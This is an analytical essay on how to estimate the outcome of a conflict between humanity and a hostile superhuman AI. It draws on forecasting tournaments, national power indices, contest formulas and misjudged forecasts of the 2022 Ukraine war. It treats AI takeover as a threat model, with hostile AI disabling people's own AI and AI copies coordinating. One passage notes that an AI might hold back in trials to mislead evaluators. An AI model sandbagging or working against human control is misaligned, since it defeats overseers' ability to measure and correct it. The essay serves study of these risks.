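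A medical trial of GPT-4 shows the same pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors who could use GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those who could not. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, even though GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

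According to Nielsen, Kasparov similarly thought that the World Team had probably gone wrong at one point in the 1999 game by relying too much on its engines. He praised one of his helpers for knowing when to use the computer and when to ignore it. As engines get stronger, the positions in which it is right to ignore them become rarer and harder for people to recognise.

These experiments are limited evidence about the human side in a conflict, because most of them measured one person with one AI system, often on a short task. An organisation can instead assign each whole task to people or to the AI, whichever is better at it. It then does each task as well as the better of the two, provided it knows which that is. It would often know for tasks like diagnosis, where someone can check the answers later, but much less often for strategy.

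People can still contribute to much current work. None of the six leading models that Epoch tested in November 2026 met the standard Epoch sets for its own staff. The pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found suggests that people and AI together would do better on such tasks than either alone. If AI later surpasses people on those tasks as well, the human side's performance will depend mostly on the AI systems it controls, and the people may slightly reduce it.

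If people have AI of their own, the gap that matters is between the hostile AI and people using theirs. Suppose that, on some agreed scale, people without AI are at 50, the best AI they control is at 90 and a hostile AI is at 100. The hostile AI is 50 points ahead of people alone but only about 10 ahead of people who let their own AI do the work. If both AI systems improve by 100 points, the hostile AI's lead over unaided people grows to 150, while its lead over assisted people stays at about 10. Comparing an AI with unaided people can therefore greatly overstate its advantage. The two strongest public models were roughly level on the Epoch index in November 2026, so the gap between the best AI and the second best can be small.

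The smaller figure applies only while people can rely on their own AI. If the hostile system disables it, or exploits a weakness that both AIs share, the gap in this example grows from 10 points to 50 during the contest. Forecasting the result therefore requires both figures and an estimate of how likely people are to lose their AI.

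## Forecasting tournaments between AI and groups of people

In forecasting tournaments, AI systems, individual people and crowds answer the same questions about future events and are scored in the same way. The questions cover elections, prices, wars and other real-world events, so doing well takes broader knowledge than chess does. There are also hundreds of questions, whereas the World Team played Kasparov only once. The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. How much more accurate they could become depends partly on how predictable the events are.

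### Scoring a probability

Suppose someone gives a 70 per cent chance that two countries will sign a treaty by June. Neither result would show that the forecast was wrong, so judging a forecaster requires many forecasts and a rule for scoring them. The usual rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the countries sign and 0.49 if they don't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25.

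If the event's true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is the penalty for misjudging the probability. It is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by giving their honest opinion. The other term, *p*(1 − *p*), comes from chance and is the same for everyone. When *p* is 0.7, a forecaster who says 0.7 scores 0.21 on average, and one who says 0.6 scores 0.22.

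Because the formula squares the error, improvements change the score less as forecasters get better. An error of 20 percentage points adds 0.04 to the score, an error of 10 points adds 0.01, and an error of 5 points adds 0.0025.

The chance term also makes a score hard to interpret by itself. Anyone can get an excellent score by forecasting that the sun will rise, so a fair comparison requires forecasters to answer the same questions at the same time.

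### Questions with no answer yet

Testing AI on past events is quickest, but a model may have learned the outcomes in training or may find them in a web search. The system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) scored 0.108 on two sets of questions about events that had already happened, against 0.111 for expert forecasters (lower is better). *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by the forecasting website Metaculus, notes that 1.65 per cent of the system's search results leaked later information. Even a small leak could matter, because knowing the answers to 3 per cent of the questions would be enough to produce the system's whole lead.

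*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of the same name, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that uses only questions nobody can answer yet. Every two weeks, a program picks 1,000 questions from nine sources. Some are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where many people have already given or traded on a probability. The program writes the others, called "dataset questions", from regularly updated statistics. An example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 per cent. AI teams have 24 hours to answer, which is too little time for people to answer 1,000 questions by hand and submit the answers as a machine's.

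To compare AI with people, Karger and colleagues gave 200 of the questions to 500 members of the public and to 39 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Each question received about 49 answers from the public and 8 from the superforecasters, and the median of a group's answers served as its forecast.

Metaculus runs its own contest between bots and ten professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals answered 99 of these, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that no bot could copy them. Metaculus compared the two sides on those 99 questions. It formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that a bot could not join the team through luck on the 99. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was again the median of its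 members' forecasts.

### Standings in late 2026

In 2024 superforecasters were clearly ahead on ForecastBench, where lower scores are better, with 0.096 against 0.121 for the public. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122, even with access to the market's forecasts. In a later update, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, still behind the superforecasters. They recalled that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

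Cowen was much closer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system, the best of them, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several language models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which more often call for judgement about one-off events.

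Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the Institute has to estimate how they would have done on questions they never saw, and it admits that this estimate gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, though Karger and colleagues describe a second stage in which they could read and discuss one another's forecasts. A new round with superforecasters, planned for autumn 2026, should help settle the dispute.

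Another objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 ForecastBench entrants, and found none that reliably beat the price they had been given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. So on these questions neither the best AI nor the best experts have shown that they can beat the combined forecast of the crowds on prediction markets and forecasting websites. (Some members of those crowds are now AI systems, so the crowds are no longer purely human.)

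Metaculus's results are less open to these objections, because Pros and bots answer the same new questions each season. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question, it divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, takes the natural logarithm of the result and multiplies by 100. If the bots gave the outcome 57 per cent and the Pros gave it 70 per cent, the bots would score about −20. The figures below are from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

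| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result is nearly a tie, but Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Within that margin, the Pros could still be giving a 70 per cent probability to outcomes that the bots give 66 per cent, or the reverse. Individually, the Pros did a little better. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine of the ten in the spring.

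Combining more bots lowered the team's score. All 274 of the summer's bots together scored −12.08, far below the top ten. Many bots use the same few language models and probably make the same mistakes, and taking the median doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share. Similarly, adding voters would not have helped the World Team in a position that misled most of them.

In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot was leading the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. The rankings are unstable. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reports that only two of the people and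 two of the bots in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer.

### Chance as a limit on skill

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the people work in teams with simple tools. They argue that most of the remaining error is irreducible and that trained people are already close to the limit. If they are right, then even if AI has caught up with these people, it will not pull far ahead as it did in chess. A machine could be vastly more intelligent than any person and still forecast these events hardly any better.

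The formula shows how this could happen. When *p* is 0.7, someone who says 0.6 is within 0.01 of the best possible average score, and luck can easily reverse a difference that small. Suppose a perfect forecaster and a rival who always says 0.6 answer 99 independent questions, all with a true probability of 0.7. The rival finishes ahead if 64 or fewer of the events happen, and the chance of that is about 15 per cent. The average difference would reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for ruling out luck, only after roughly 340 questions.

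So a tie in a tournament of this size doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good. It also can't show whether people are near the limit, because nobody observes *p*. An election happens once, and a forecast of 70 per cent could be the best anyone could make, or the forecaster could have missed something knowable.

The 2024 results leave a lot of room, in principle, to outperform the superforecasters. On ForecastBench's dataset questions, the superforecasters scored 0.118 and the public 0.153, a difference of 0.035. Someone who knew every outcome would have scored 0, and their lead over the superforecasters would have been more than three times the superforecasters' lead over the public. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with their critics about how much of that lead was obtainable in advance.

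Alexander, who generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others and has found no decisive refutation. He expects the next two years to settle it, since AI will either level off near the best people or keep improving. The present standings fit both views. The bots gained about one point between spring and summer, but Wilson found that a change this small could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence of levelling off.

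### Information, repetition and action

Chance limits how low a forecaster's average score can go, but the limit is lower for a forecaster who knows more. Suppose ten events each look 70 per cent likely, but more research would show that five are 95 per cent likely and five are 45 per cent likely. The average is still 70 per cent, so the original forecasts were reasonable. But with the research, the best average score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, because part of what looked like chance was missing information.

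AI systems are good at finding such information. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. De Neufville says that AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. A human team could read the same files given time, which is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can get close to the limit. But nobody pays a team of experts to spend weeks on every minor question, whereas Alexander got an AI forecast based on 212 sources in five minutes for $8.

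An edge that barely shows in the Brier score can also be worth a lot if it is used repeatedly. Suppose a prediction market puts an event at 60 per cent and a forecaster correctly puts it at 70. Their Brier scores differ by only 0.01 on average. A contract costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens. A single bet loses 30 per cent of the time, but 100 independent bets make an average profit of $10 on $60, with only about a 1 per cent chance of an overall loss.

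The gains grow faster if the bettor reinvests them. Staking a quarter of one's money on each bet would typically increase it by about 2.2 per cent per bet, and about 500 bets would turn $35 into $2 million. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had done that on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. It couldn't continue at that rate, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and others with similar systems were competing for the rest. The profit from better forecasting is therefore also limited by how many opportunities there are to use it and by who else can forecast as well.

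More importantly for a conflict, a forecaster takes *p* as given, while someone who acts can change it. If a bill has a 70 per cent chance of passing, the best possible forecast is 70 per cent. A lobbyist who wins over two doubtful members might raise the chance to 90 per cent without being able to forecast anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares call this steering, and a limit on prediction doesn't automatically limit it. Stockfish, for example, wins at chess because it chooses half the moves, even though players can't predict a game between equals.

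Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the tools for taking action have limits too. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, and think human ability is near the maximum there too. This reply would not cover building weapons or breaking into computers.

Opponents can also change their plans to make a forecast wrong. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* observes that governments react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain. If a government learns that its enemy expects an attack in the north, it can attack in the south. A forecaster who predicts interest rates very well may therefore do much worse against someone who is trying to be unpredictable.

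### From forecasting to conflict

Planning relies on conditional forecasts, which these tournaments mostly omit. To choose between two actions, a planner has to predict what would happen after each, but only the prediction about the action taken can be checked. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts, although it had caught up on ordinary questions.

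A correct conditional forecast can still mislead a planner. For example, an economy may usually do badly after one party wins because voters choose that party when times are already bad. Correctly forecasting the bad economy wouldn't show whether electing the party does any harm. The Institute is therefore testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This test comes much closer to measuring the ability that matters in a conflict, though only inside a game.

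Tournament questions are also short-term and fairly ordinary. *AIA Forecaster* criticises ForecastBench for including questions about chess players' ratings, and Metaculus for including questions about podcast rankings. A conflict with a superhuman AI would be unlike anything in the record, and good forecasters have done badly on questions about AI. Earlier in 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, within the year. AI did solve one in that time. One such miss could be bad luck, but Alexander says that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

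Forecasters in a tournament are given the questions, but people facing a hidden threat would first have to think of asking about it. A perfect answer would help only if they had the means and time to respond. The side with worse forecasts might also have more soldiers, factories or computers.

The betting AI could lose 30 bets in every 100 and still get rich because no single loss ruined it. Judging the chances slightly better than an opponent helps only slightly in a conflict decided by one event, but it could be decisive in a conflict made up of hundreds of separate decisions, provided neither side can be eliminated early.

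## National power indices and the outcomes of wars

A conflict between humanity and an AI would involve whole societies, including their industries, armies and governments. Political scientists began rating the strength of such societies with a single number in the 1960s. Their most widely used measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, from the Correlates of War Project, which collects data on wars and the states that fight them. The latest edition of the index's data, *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers 1816 to 2022, so researchers can compare the index with the results of two centuries of disputes.

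### An average of six shares

The index uses six quantities: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. For each one, researchers divide a country's figure by the world total for that year. If the resulting shares are *q*₁ to *q*₆, then

index = (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *q*₄ + *q*₅ + *q*₆) / 6

In an example from the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), a country's shares of the world total on six measures are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076. Their average is 0.031, so the country has about 3 per cent of the world's measured capabilities. A country with all the world's people, soldiers and steelworks would score 1. The United States in 1945 had the highest real score, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a manual page for software that conflict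 researchers use. Its score was so high partly because much of the industry of Europe and Japan lay in ruins, and a country's share can rise without any growth at home when other countries produce less.

Because of a typing error, an early edition listed Russia's military personnel in 2000 as 15,200 thousand instead of 1,004 thousand. This one wrong figure more than doubled Russia's index, from 0.05 to 0.11. Since the index averages six shares, a rise of 0.06 means that Russia's share of the world's soldiers rose by six times as much, or about 36 percentage points, from roughly 4 per cent to 40 per cent. The error also cut every other country's share of the world's soldiers by more than a third.

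To compare two countries, researchers usually compute a capability ratio, one country's index divided by the sum of both. If Russia and a rival are both at 0.05, the ratio is 0.5. The typing error would have raised Russia's index to about 0.11 and the ratio to about 0.69 (0.11/0.16), making Russia look like the clear favourite against an equal rival.

The index leaves out location, terrain, the quality of political institutions and the competence of leaders. The project says it omitted location because its effect depends on which two countries are being compared. An island is hard to invade, but that matters much less to a rival with a large navy. The project also says it was trying to capture what scholars agreed were the main components of national capability, not to build the best predictor of success in war, although others have used the index that way.

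The index also leaves out skill in fighting. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) explains that the military analyst Stephen Biddle sorted theories of victory into three groups, which credit superior numbers, better technology, or how well commanders use their forces. The index belongs almost entirely to the first group. This is a serious omission for the argument about superintelligence, in which the AI is supposed to start with fewer resources and win by using them better.

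### Testing the ratio on real disputes

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tested whether the capability ratio predicts who wins militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These disputes range from brief stand-offs to full wars. The ratio predicted the winners barely better than random guessing.

Part of the problem is that an average doesn't show what a country's strength consists of. Suppose North has 12 per cent of the world's people, 10 per cent of its soldiers, and 2 per cent each of its cities, steel, energy and military spending. South has 2 per cent of the people and soldiers and 6.5 per cent of each of the other four. Both have an index of 0.05, so the ratio is 0.5, although few generals would regard the two countries as interchangeable.

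Britain won the Opium Wars even though China's economy and military budget were more than twice as large as Britain's, and China had an army of 800,000 against a British expedition of 7,000. Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, thinks such totals mislead because a poor, populous country has to spend most of what it produces on feeding and policing its own people. His alternative multiplies GDP by GDP per person. A country of a billion people who produce $1,000 each and a country of 50 million who produce $20,000 each both have a GDP of $1 trillion, but on Beckley's measure the second is 20 times as powerful. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* prefers this measure to the standard index. On the standard index, China had supposedly drawn level with the United States more than a decade earlier, yet the American navy was still sailing through waters that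 China claimed.

Countries also don't use everything they have. *Deficiency of Disparity*, an article whose cases include the Russo-Japanese War and the war in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021, objects that comparing national totals assumes each side mobilises its whole economy, and ignores whether an army is ready and can reach the battlefield. If a state is ten times as strong as its enemy but commits only 5 per cent of its strength, while the enemy commits everything, it has half as much in the field as the enemy does.

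Selection on the index seems to explain little of the ratio's failure. It could matter because a country facing hopeless odds can give way before anyone makes a threat, so the disputes on record may be mostly those in which the raw numbers were a bad guide. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, found that pairs of countries with a bigger imbalance were less likely to have an armed confrontation, but the effect was negligible in size.

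### A score learned from past disputes

Carroll and Kenkel then built another measure from the same six quantities. They kept the components separate and combined the predictions of several machine-learning methods to find which patterns were associated with victory in past disputes. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations score is the estimated probability that country A would win if it fought country B. It predicted outcomes an order of magnitude better than the capability ratio did.

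Ten times a very small improvement can still be modest. If the ratio removed 2 per cent of the error left by guessing, a score ten times as good would remove only 20 per cent. So the result doesn't mean that wars have become easy to forecast, but it does show that the six quantities contained useful information that researchers discarded by averaging them.

Carroll and Kenkel replaced the standard measure with the new score in 18 earlier studies that had used power as a control. This usually improved the fit, including on data not used to fit the models. The new score also changed the conclusion of a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues. With it, Carroll and Kenkel found that conflict is always most likely when one state is much stronger but gets the smaller share of the benefits.

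*The Balance of Power and War* advises students that the rival measures of power all correlate strongly, so the choice of measure is unlikely to change their results much. This is compatible with Carroll and Kenkel's finding. Nearly any measure will rank the United States above Luxembourg, and a great many pairs of countries are that lopsided, so two measures can rank most pairs the same way and still differ on the close ones, where a forecast is useful.

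The method behind the new score had to learn from the outcomes of many conflicts how to combine quantities such as steel and soldiers. Nobody could have worked this out from the six quantities alone. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to measure the gap between humanity and an AI by collecting facts about each. Someone might have all the relevant facts, such as benchmark scores, computing power, factories and numbers of people, and still not know how to weigh them.

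### What could serve as past cases for AI

To learn such weights for AI, researchers would need many contests in which both sides were measured beforehand. Each side would also have to win some of them, as with chess ratings.

Staged attacks on computer networks look more promising than games as a source of data. Games supply plenty of cases, but a score fitted to them would mostly measure skill at games. Researchers could have AI systems attack networks that people defend, and record the AI's benchmark scores, its computing budget, the defenders' experience and tools, and whether the attack succeeded. After several hundred trials, they could fit a score as Carroll and Kenkel did, then test it on a new AI system and new defenders. The stakes would be low, as they are in many militarised disputes.

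Such a score would be least reliable for a superhuman AI, the case where people most want it. Carroll and Kenkel could predict the outcome of a dispute between two states because the record included many fairly similar states. A superhuman AI would be well outside the range of the systems in the trials, and a pattern found among weaker systems might not hold for it. The results would also be misleading if an AI held back in the trials.

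Wars between societies with very different technology, such as the Opium Wars, come closer in scale to the gap between humanity and a superhuman AI, but both sides were human and thought at the same speed. It isn't clear which column of the table an AI's main advantages would go in.

### Whether power can be added up

Nicholas Kitchen, an international relations scholar at the University of Surrey, argues in *Methods of National Power Analysis* (2026) that no formula for total national power can succeed, because there is no such quantity. He defines power as the opportunity to get one's way within a social relationship, even against resistance. By this definition, a country has power over particular people on particular issues. Its soldiers and money are only the means, and their effect depends on the situation. Kitchen compares them to a bottle of whisky, which makes people more or less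 drunk depending on who drinks it and in what company.

Adding up a state's resources would require a common unit, but aircraft, diplomats and control of a payments system have none, and a government can't readily convert one into another. If states wanted power for only one purpose, analysts could weight each resource by how much it served that purpose, but states have many. Kitchen concludes that index makers choose their weights more or less arbitrarily, then judge the results by whether the ranking looks right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same complaint about scores for general intelligence.

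Many of the indices' components are also poor measures of what analysts care about. Military spending rises when pensions cost more or officials steal more. In 2014 Nigeria updated the way it calculated GDP, and the figure rose by 89 per cent. Many of the formulas would have implied that Nigeria had become nearly twice as powerful, which no serious scholar believed.

Kitchen thinks measurement can work within a single domain, particularly in finance, trade and technology, where most things have a price. Even there, analysts first have to decide what kind of advantage counts. In some domains being first is enough, while in others the gap between two rivals or the gap from the leader matters. Military power is harder to measure, because nobody can combine ships, tanks and cyber weapons into one figure without assuming what sort of war they are for.

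There is still a reasonable case for indices. Kitchen accepts that they are a useful baseline for studying broad patterns over long periods, and that governments need some assessment of power to plan. An index can also be checked. Anybody can look up the six quantities, find a typing error, or test the ratio against the historical record and report that it predicts poorly, as Carroll and Kenkel did. Expert judgement is harder to check, and it has not obviously predicted outcomes better. According to the Dupuy Institute, Biddle found that predictions based on how well armies use their forces also had a poor record.

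The Dispute Outcome Expectations score also avoids much of Kitchen's criticism, because it describes a pair of states rather than a single state and its weights come from dispute outcomes. It can't include how much each side cares about the particular dispute. Kitchen points out that a strong but half-hearted state may win the first confrontation and then lose interest, while its opponent continues the dispute.

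Kitchen holds that a defeat does not prove the loser was weaker. Few people would say that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam, although it failed to achieve its aims in the war. If power is only a probability of winning, the stronger side will sometimes lose. This view is sensible, but it makes a claim about which of two sides is stronger almost impossible to refute, because their war happens once. Testing such claims requires pooling many pairs of opponents, which again requires past cases.

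Kitchen recommends simulations such as war games, in which people play the two sides, to find out how much an advantage matters in practice. This is a good idea for states, but it would help less with a superhuman AI, because no human player could choose moves well enough to show how good the AI's plan would be. A war game can still show how a human government might react to a setback.

The human side would be an alliance, so its strength is also hard to add up. Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay argue that an alliance's strength is not the sum of its members' capabilities, according to *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size*, a summary of their study. Allies leave the fighting to one another and compete among themselves, so how much each contributes depends on its incentives. Adding up everything that all countries own would therefore overstate what they would bring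 to a common defence. Adding up the capabilities of a million AI copies could overstate their strength in the same way, though Yudkowsky and Soares expect copies to coordinate much better than people do.

### How far an advantage turns into victory

Even a perfect measure of strength would not be enough to forecast a winner, because contests differ in decisiveness. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's strength or effort into a chance of winning. They use it for sports and tournaments as well as for conflict, as Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note. A common version is

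chance that A wins = *A*^*s* / (*A*^*s* + *B*^*s*)

Here *A* and *B* are the strengths of the two sides and *s* is the decisiveness of the contest. The odds of winning are the ratio of the strengths raised to the power *s*. If *s* is 0, each side has an even chance of winning, whatever its strength. As *s* grows, even a side that is only slightly stronger becomes nearly certain to win.

| A's strength compared with B's | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 3 | *s* = 10 |
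|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 51% | 52% | 57% | 72% |
| 2 times | 59% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 10 times | 76% | 91% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

If the capability ratio is read as a chance of winning, it is this formula with *s* set to 1. The Elo formula is the same formula with *s* set to 1 and a player's strength set to 10^(rating/400). A two-to-one advantage is worth about 120 rating points when *s* is 1 and about 361 when *s* is 3.

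Chess players never have to estimate *s* separately, because their ratings come from results and a more decisive game produces wider rating gaps. People need a separate estimate only when they measure strength in some other way before the contest, for example in soldiers, money or computing power. They then need to know how much a doubling of soldiers or computing power raises the odds of winning, which can differ between kinds of contest.

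For a conflict between humanity and an AI, nobody knows the size of the AI's advantage or the value of *s*. If the advantage is between two and ten times and *s* is between 0.5 and 3, the AI's chance of winning is between 59 and 99.9 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the result as an easy call, which would seem to require a chance of at least 99 per cent. To reach that, the AI would need an advantage of 99 times if *s* is 1, but only about 4.6 times if *s* is 3 and 1.6 times if *s* is 10. Depending on *s*, the AI could therefore win nearly every time with a modest advantage, or people could have a fair chance against an enormous one.

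When decisiveness is high, mistakes about strength also distort the forecast more. Counting only troops, China had an advantage of 114 to 1 in the Opium Wars, which it lost. With *s* at 1, the formula would have given China a 99 per cent chance of winning, and with *s* at 3, odds of about 1.5 million to one. If the AI is equally likely to have twice humanity's strength or half of it, the formula gives each side a 50 per cent chance of winning, whatever the value of *s*.

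In principle, researchers can estimate *s* from records. If the stronger side always had a two-to-one advantage, about 35 independent contests would usually be enough to tell whether *s* was 1 or 3. Researchers would also have to choose a formula. In the main alternative to the ratio formula, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths. An army of 2,000 facing 1,000 then has the same chance of winning as an army of 102,000 facing 101,000. The ratio formula with *s* at 1 gives the larger army a 67 per cent chance in the first case and just over 50 per cent in the second. The economist Hwang reports no consensus about which formula is more realistic. He proposed a formula that includes both as limiting cases, and estimated the different versions from battles in seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War.

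The choice of formula matters if the AI and humanity both grow stronger. Suppose the AI has a strength of 2 and humanity 1, and both then become five times as strong. The AI's chance of winning stays the same under the ratio formula but rises from 73 per cent to more than 99 per cent under the difference formula, 1/(1 + e^(*B* − *A*)).

Decisiveness depends on how a conflict is divided into battles as well as on the kind of conflict. Suppose a war consists of eleven independent battles, and the side that wins most of them wins the war. If one side is twice as strong and *s* is 1 in each battle, it has a 67 per cent chance of winning any one battle but an 88 per cent chance of winning the war, about the same as in a single battle with *s* at 3. With 101 battles it would almost never lose. But if the first battle cripples the loser, the other ten hardly matter and the stronger side's chance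 of winning the war falls back towards 67 per cent. The stronger side should therefore prefer a long series of small contests to a single decisive one, and the weaker side the reverse.

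## Estimates made before a fight: Ukraine in 2022 and AI today

Analysts had years of data on both armies before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but many still misjudged the result badly. Two weeks before the invasion, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Senator Angus King later said that officials had told senators to expect Kyiv to fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that Kyiv would fall within hours.

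Ukraine kept Kyiv, and Russian forces withdrew from around the capital after a few weeks. Later that year Ukraine drove them back near Kharkiv and retook the city of Kherson. But Russia still held 18 per cent of the country in October 2024, down from a peak of 27, according to Peter Rutland's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024). Rutland thought that if the war had ended then, historians would have called it a Russian victory. The forecasts were wrong that Russia would win quickly, but a forecast that it would end up with more land would have looked much better.

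In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a CSIS study of the failure, historians Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien reviewed 181 pieces of analysis, mostly think-tank reports and articles in major media. They found that 10 to 20 analysts dominated the discussion and regularly endorsed one another's work. The agreement among so many publications was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed. Similarly, adding bots built on the same few language models did not improve Metaculus's forecasts.

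### Equipment, organisation and will

The estimates counted what each country owned, which was a bigger problem than any miscounting. Hew Strachan's foreword to Cohen and O'Brien's study gives the totals that people were using: 900,000 active Russian troops to 209,000 Ukrainian, and 1,857 Russian combat aircraft to 160. But Russia had put only about 175,000 troops on the border, and Ukraine's army alone numbered about 150,000. Russia's advantage in troops was 4.3 to 1 on paper and less than 1.2 to 1 in the field. Under the ratio formula for contests, with a decisiveness of 3, Russia's chance of winning is 99 per cent at the first ratio and 61 per cent at the second. National power indices have the same weakness because they also count what a country owns.

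Some errors did concern equipment, mainly how well it would work. Analysts expected accurate Russian missile strikes to cripple Ukraine's army in the first hours, and the Russian air force to control the sky. But the air force failed to suppress Ukraine's air defences, so Ukrainian troops could move and fight back. In *Strange Debacle* (2022), Chris Dougherty, a former Pentagon adviser, counts this failure among the real surprises of the war.

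Other errors were about organisation, meaning how an army plans, supplies and commands its forces. Putin shared the invasion plan with so few people that Russia's foreign minister learned of it only on the day of the invasion. Commanders exercising in Belarus did not know they were about to lead an invasion. Merkx (2023) argues in *Russia's War in Ukraine* that this secrecy left nobody in a position to criticise the plan. The planners assumed that Russia would quickly capture and execute Ukraine's leaders, and that most Ukrainians would welcome the invaders or stay passive. According to Dougherty, once the fighting started, Russian commanders sent small units into ambushes without the supporting forces that their own doctrine required.

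Analysts also underestimated Ukrainians' will to fight. They described a country divided between east and west and weakened by corruption, but hardly mentioned corruption in the Russian army. Strachan thinks analysts rely mostly on counts of troops and equipment because these look exact, and so neglect will, morale and intent. He adds that fighting makes peacetime comparisons less useful, because each side looks for ways to exploit the differences between the two sides instead of matching strength with strength.

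Analysts got some facts right but misjudged which side they helped. Two analysts thought Ukraine's size made it impractical to defend, although Russia's size had helped to defeat invaders in 1812 and 1941. Before the war, analysts thought that attacking from many directions would overstretch the defenders. Afterwards, many of the same people called it a mistake that had overstretched the attackers. An analyst can have a complete list of the relevant facts and still not know which side some of them help.

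The estimates also covered one side much more carefully than the other. Cohen and O’Brien found fewer than five major think-tank reports on a possible war from Ukraine's point of view, and almost no analysts who had specialised in Ukraine. When King challenged the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency about the forecast, the general replied that his people had been "really focused on the Russian forces". British, American and Canadian instructors had trained Ukrainian troops for years and had better information, but in Britain at least, their reports went into a separate file and never reached senior officials. Research on AI is similarly lopsided. Benchmark indices cover hundreds of models, but researchers have done far less to measure how well governments and companies could resist a hostile one.

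### Whether better analysis would have helped

Critics of Cohen and O'Brien agree that the West overestimated Russia, but they doubt that better experts would have prevented the mistake. In *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023), Bettina Renz points out that specialists had written about the Russian army's poor morale, leadership and corruption for years. Nobody can count these weaknesses the way they count tanks, and their effect depends on the situation. They had not stopped Russia from getting what it wanted in Crimea and Syria. Renz also denies that specialists generally expected a quick Russian victory. She puts more blame on politicians and pundits, who after 2014 had come to see Putin as a master strategist and ignored more careful work.

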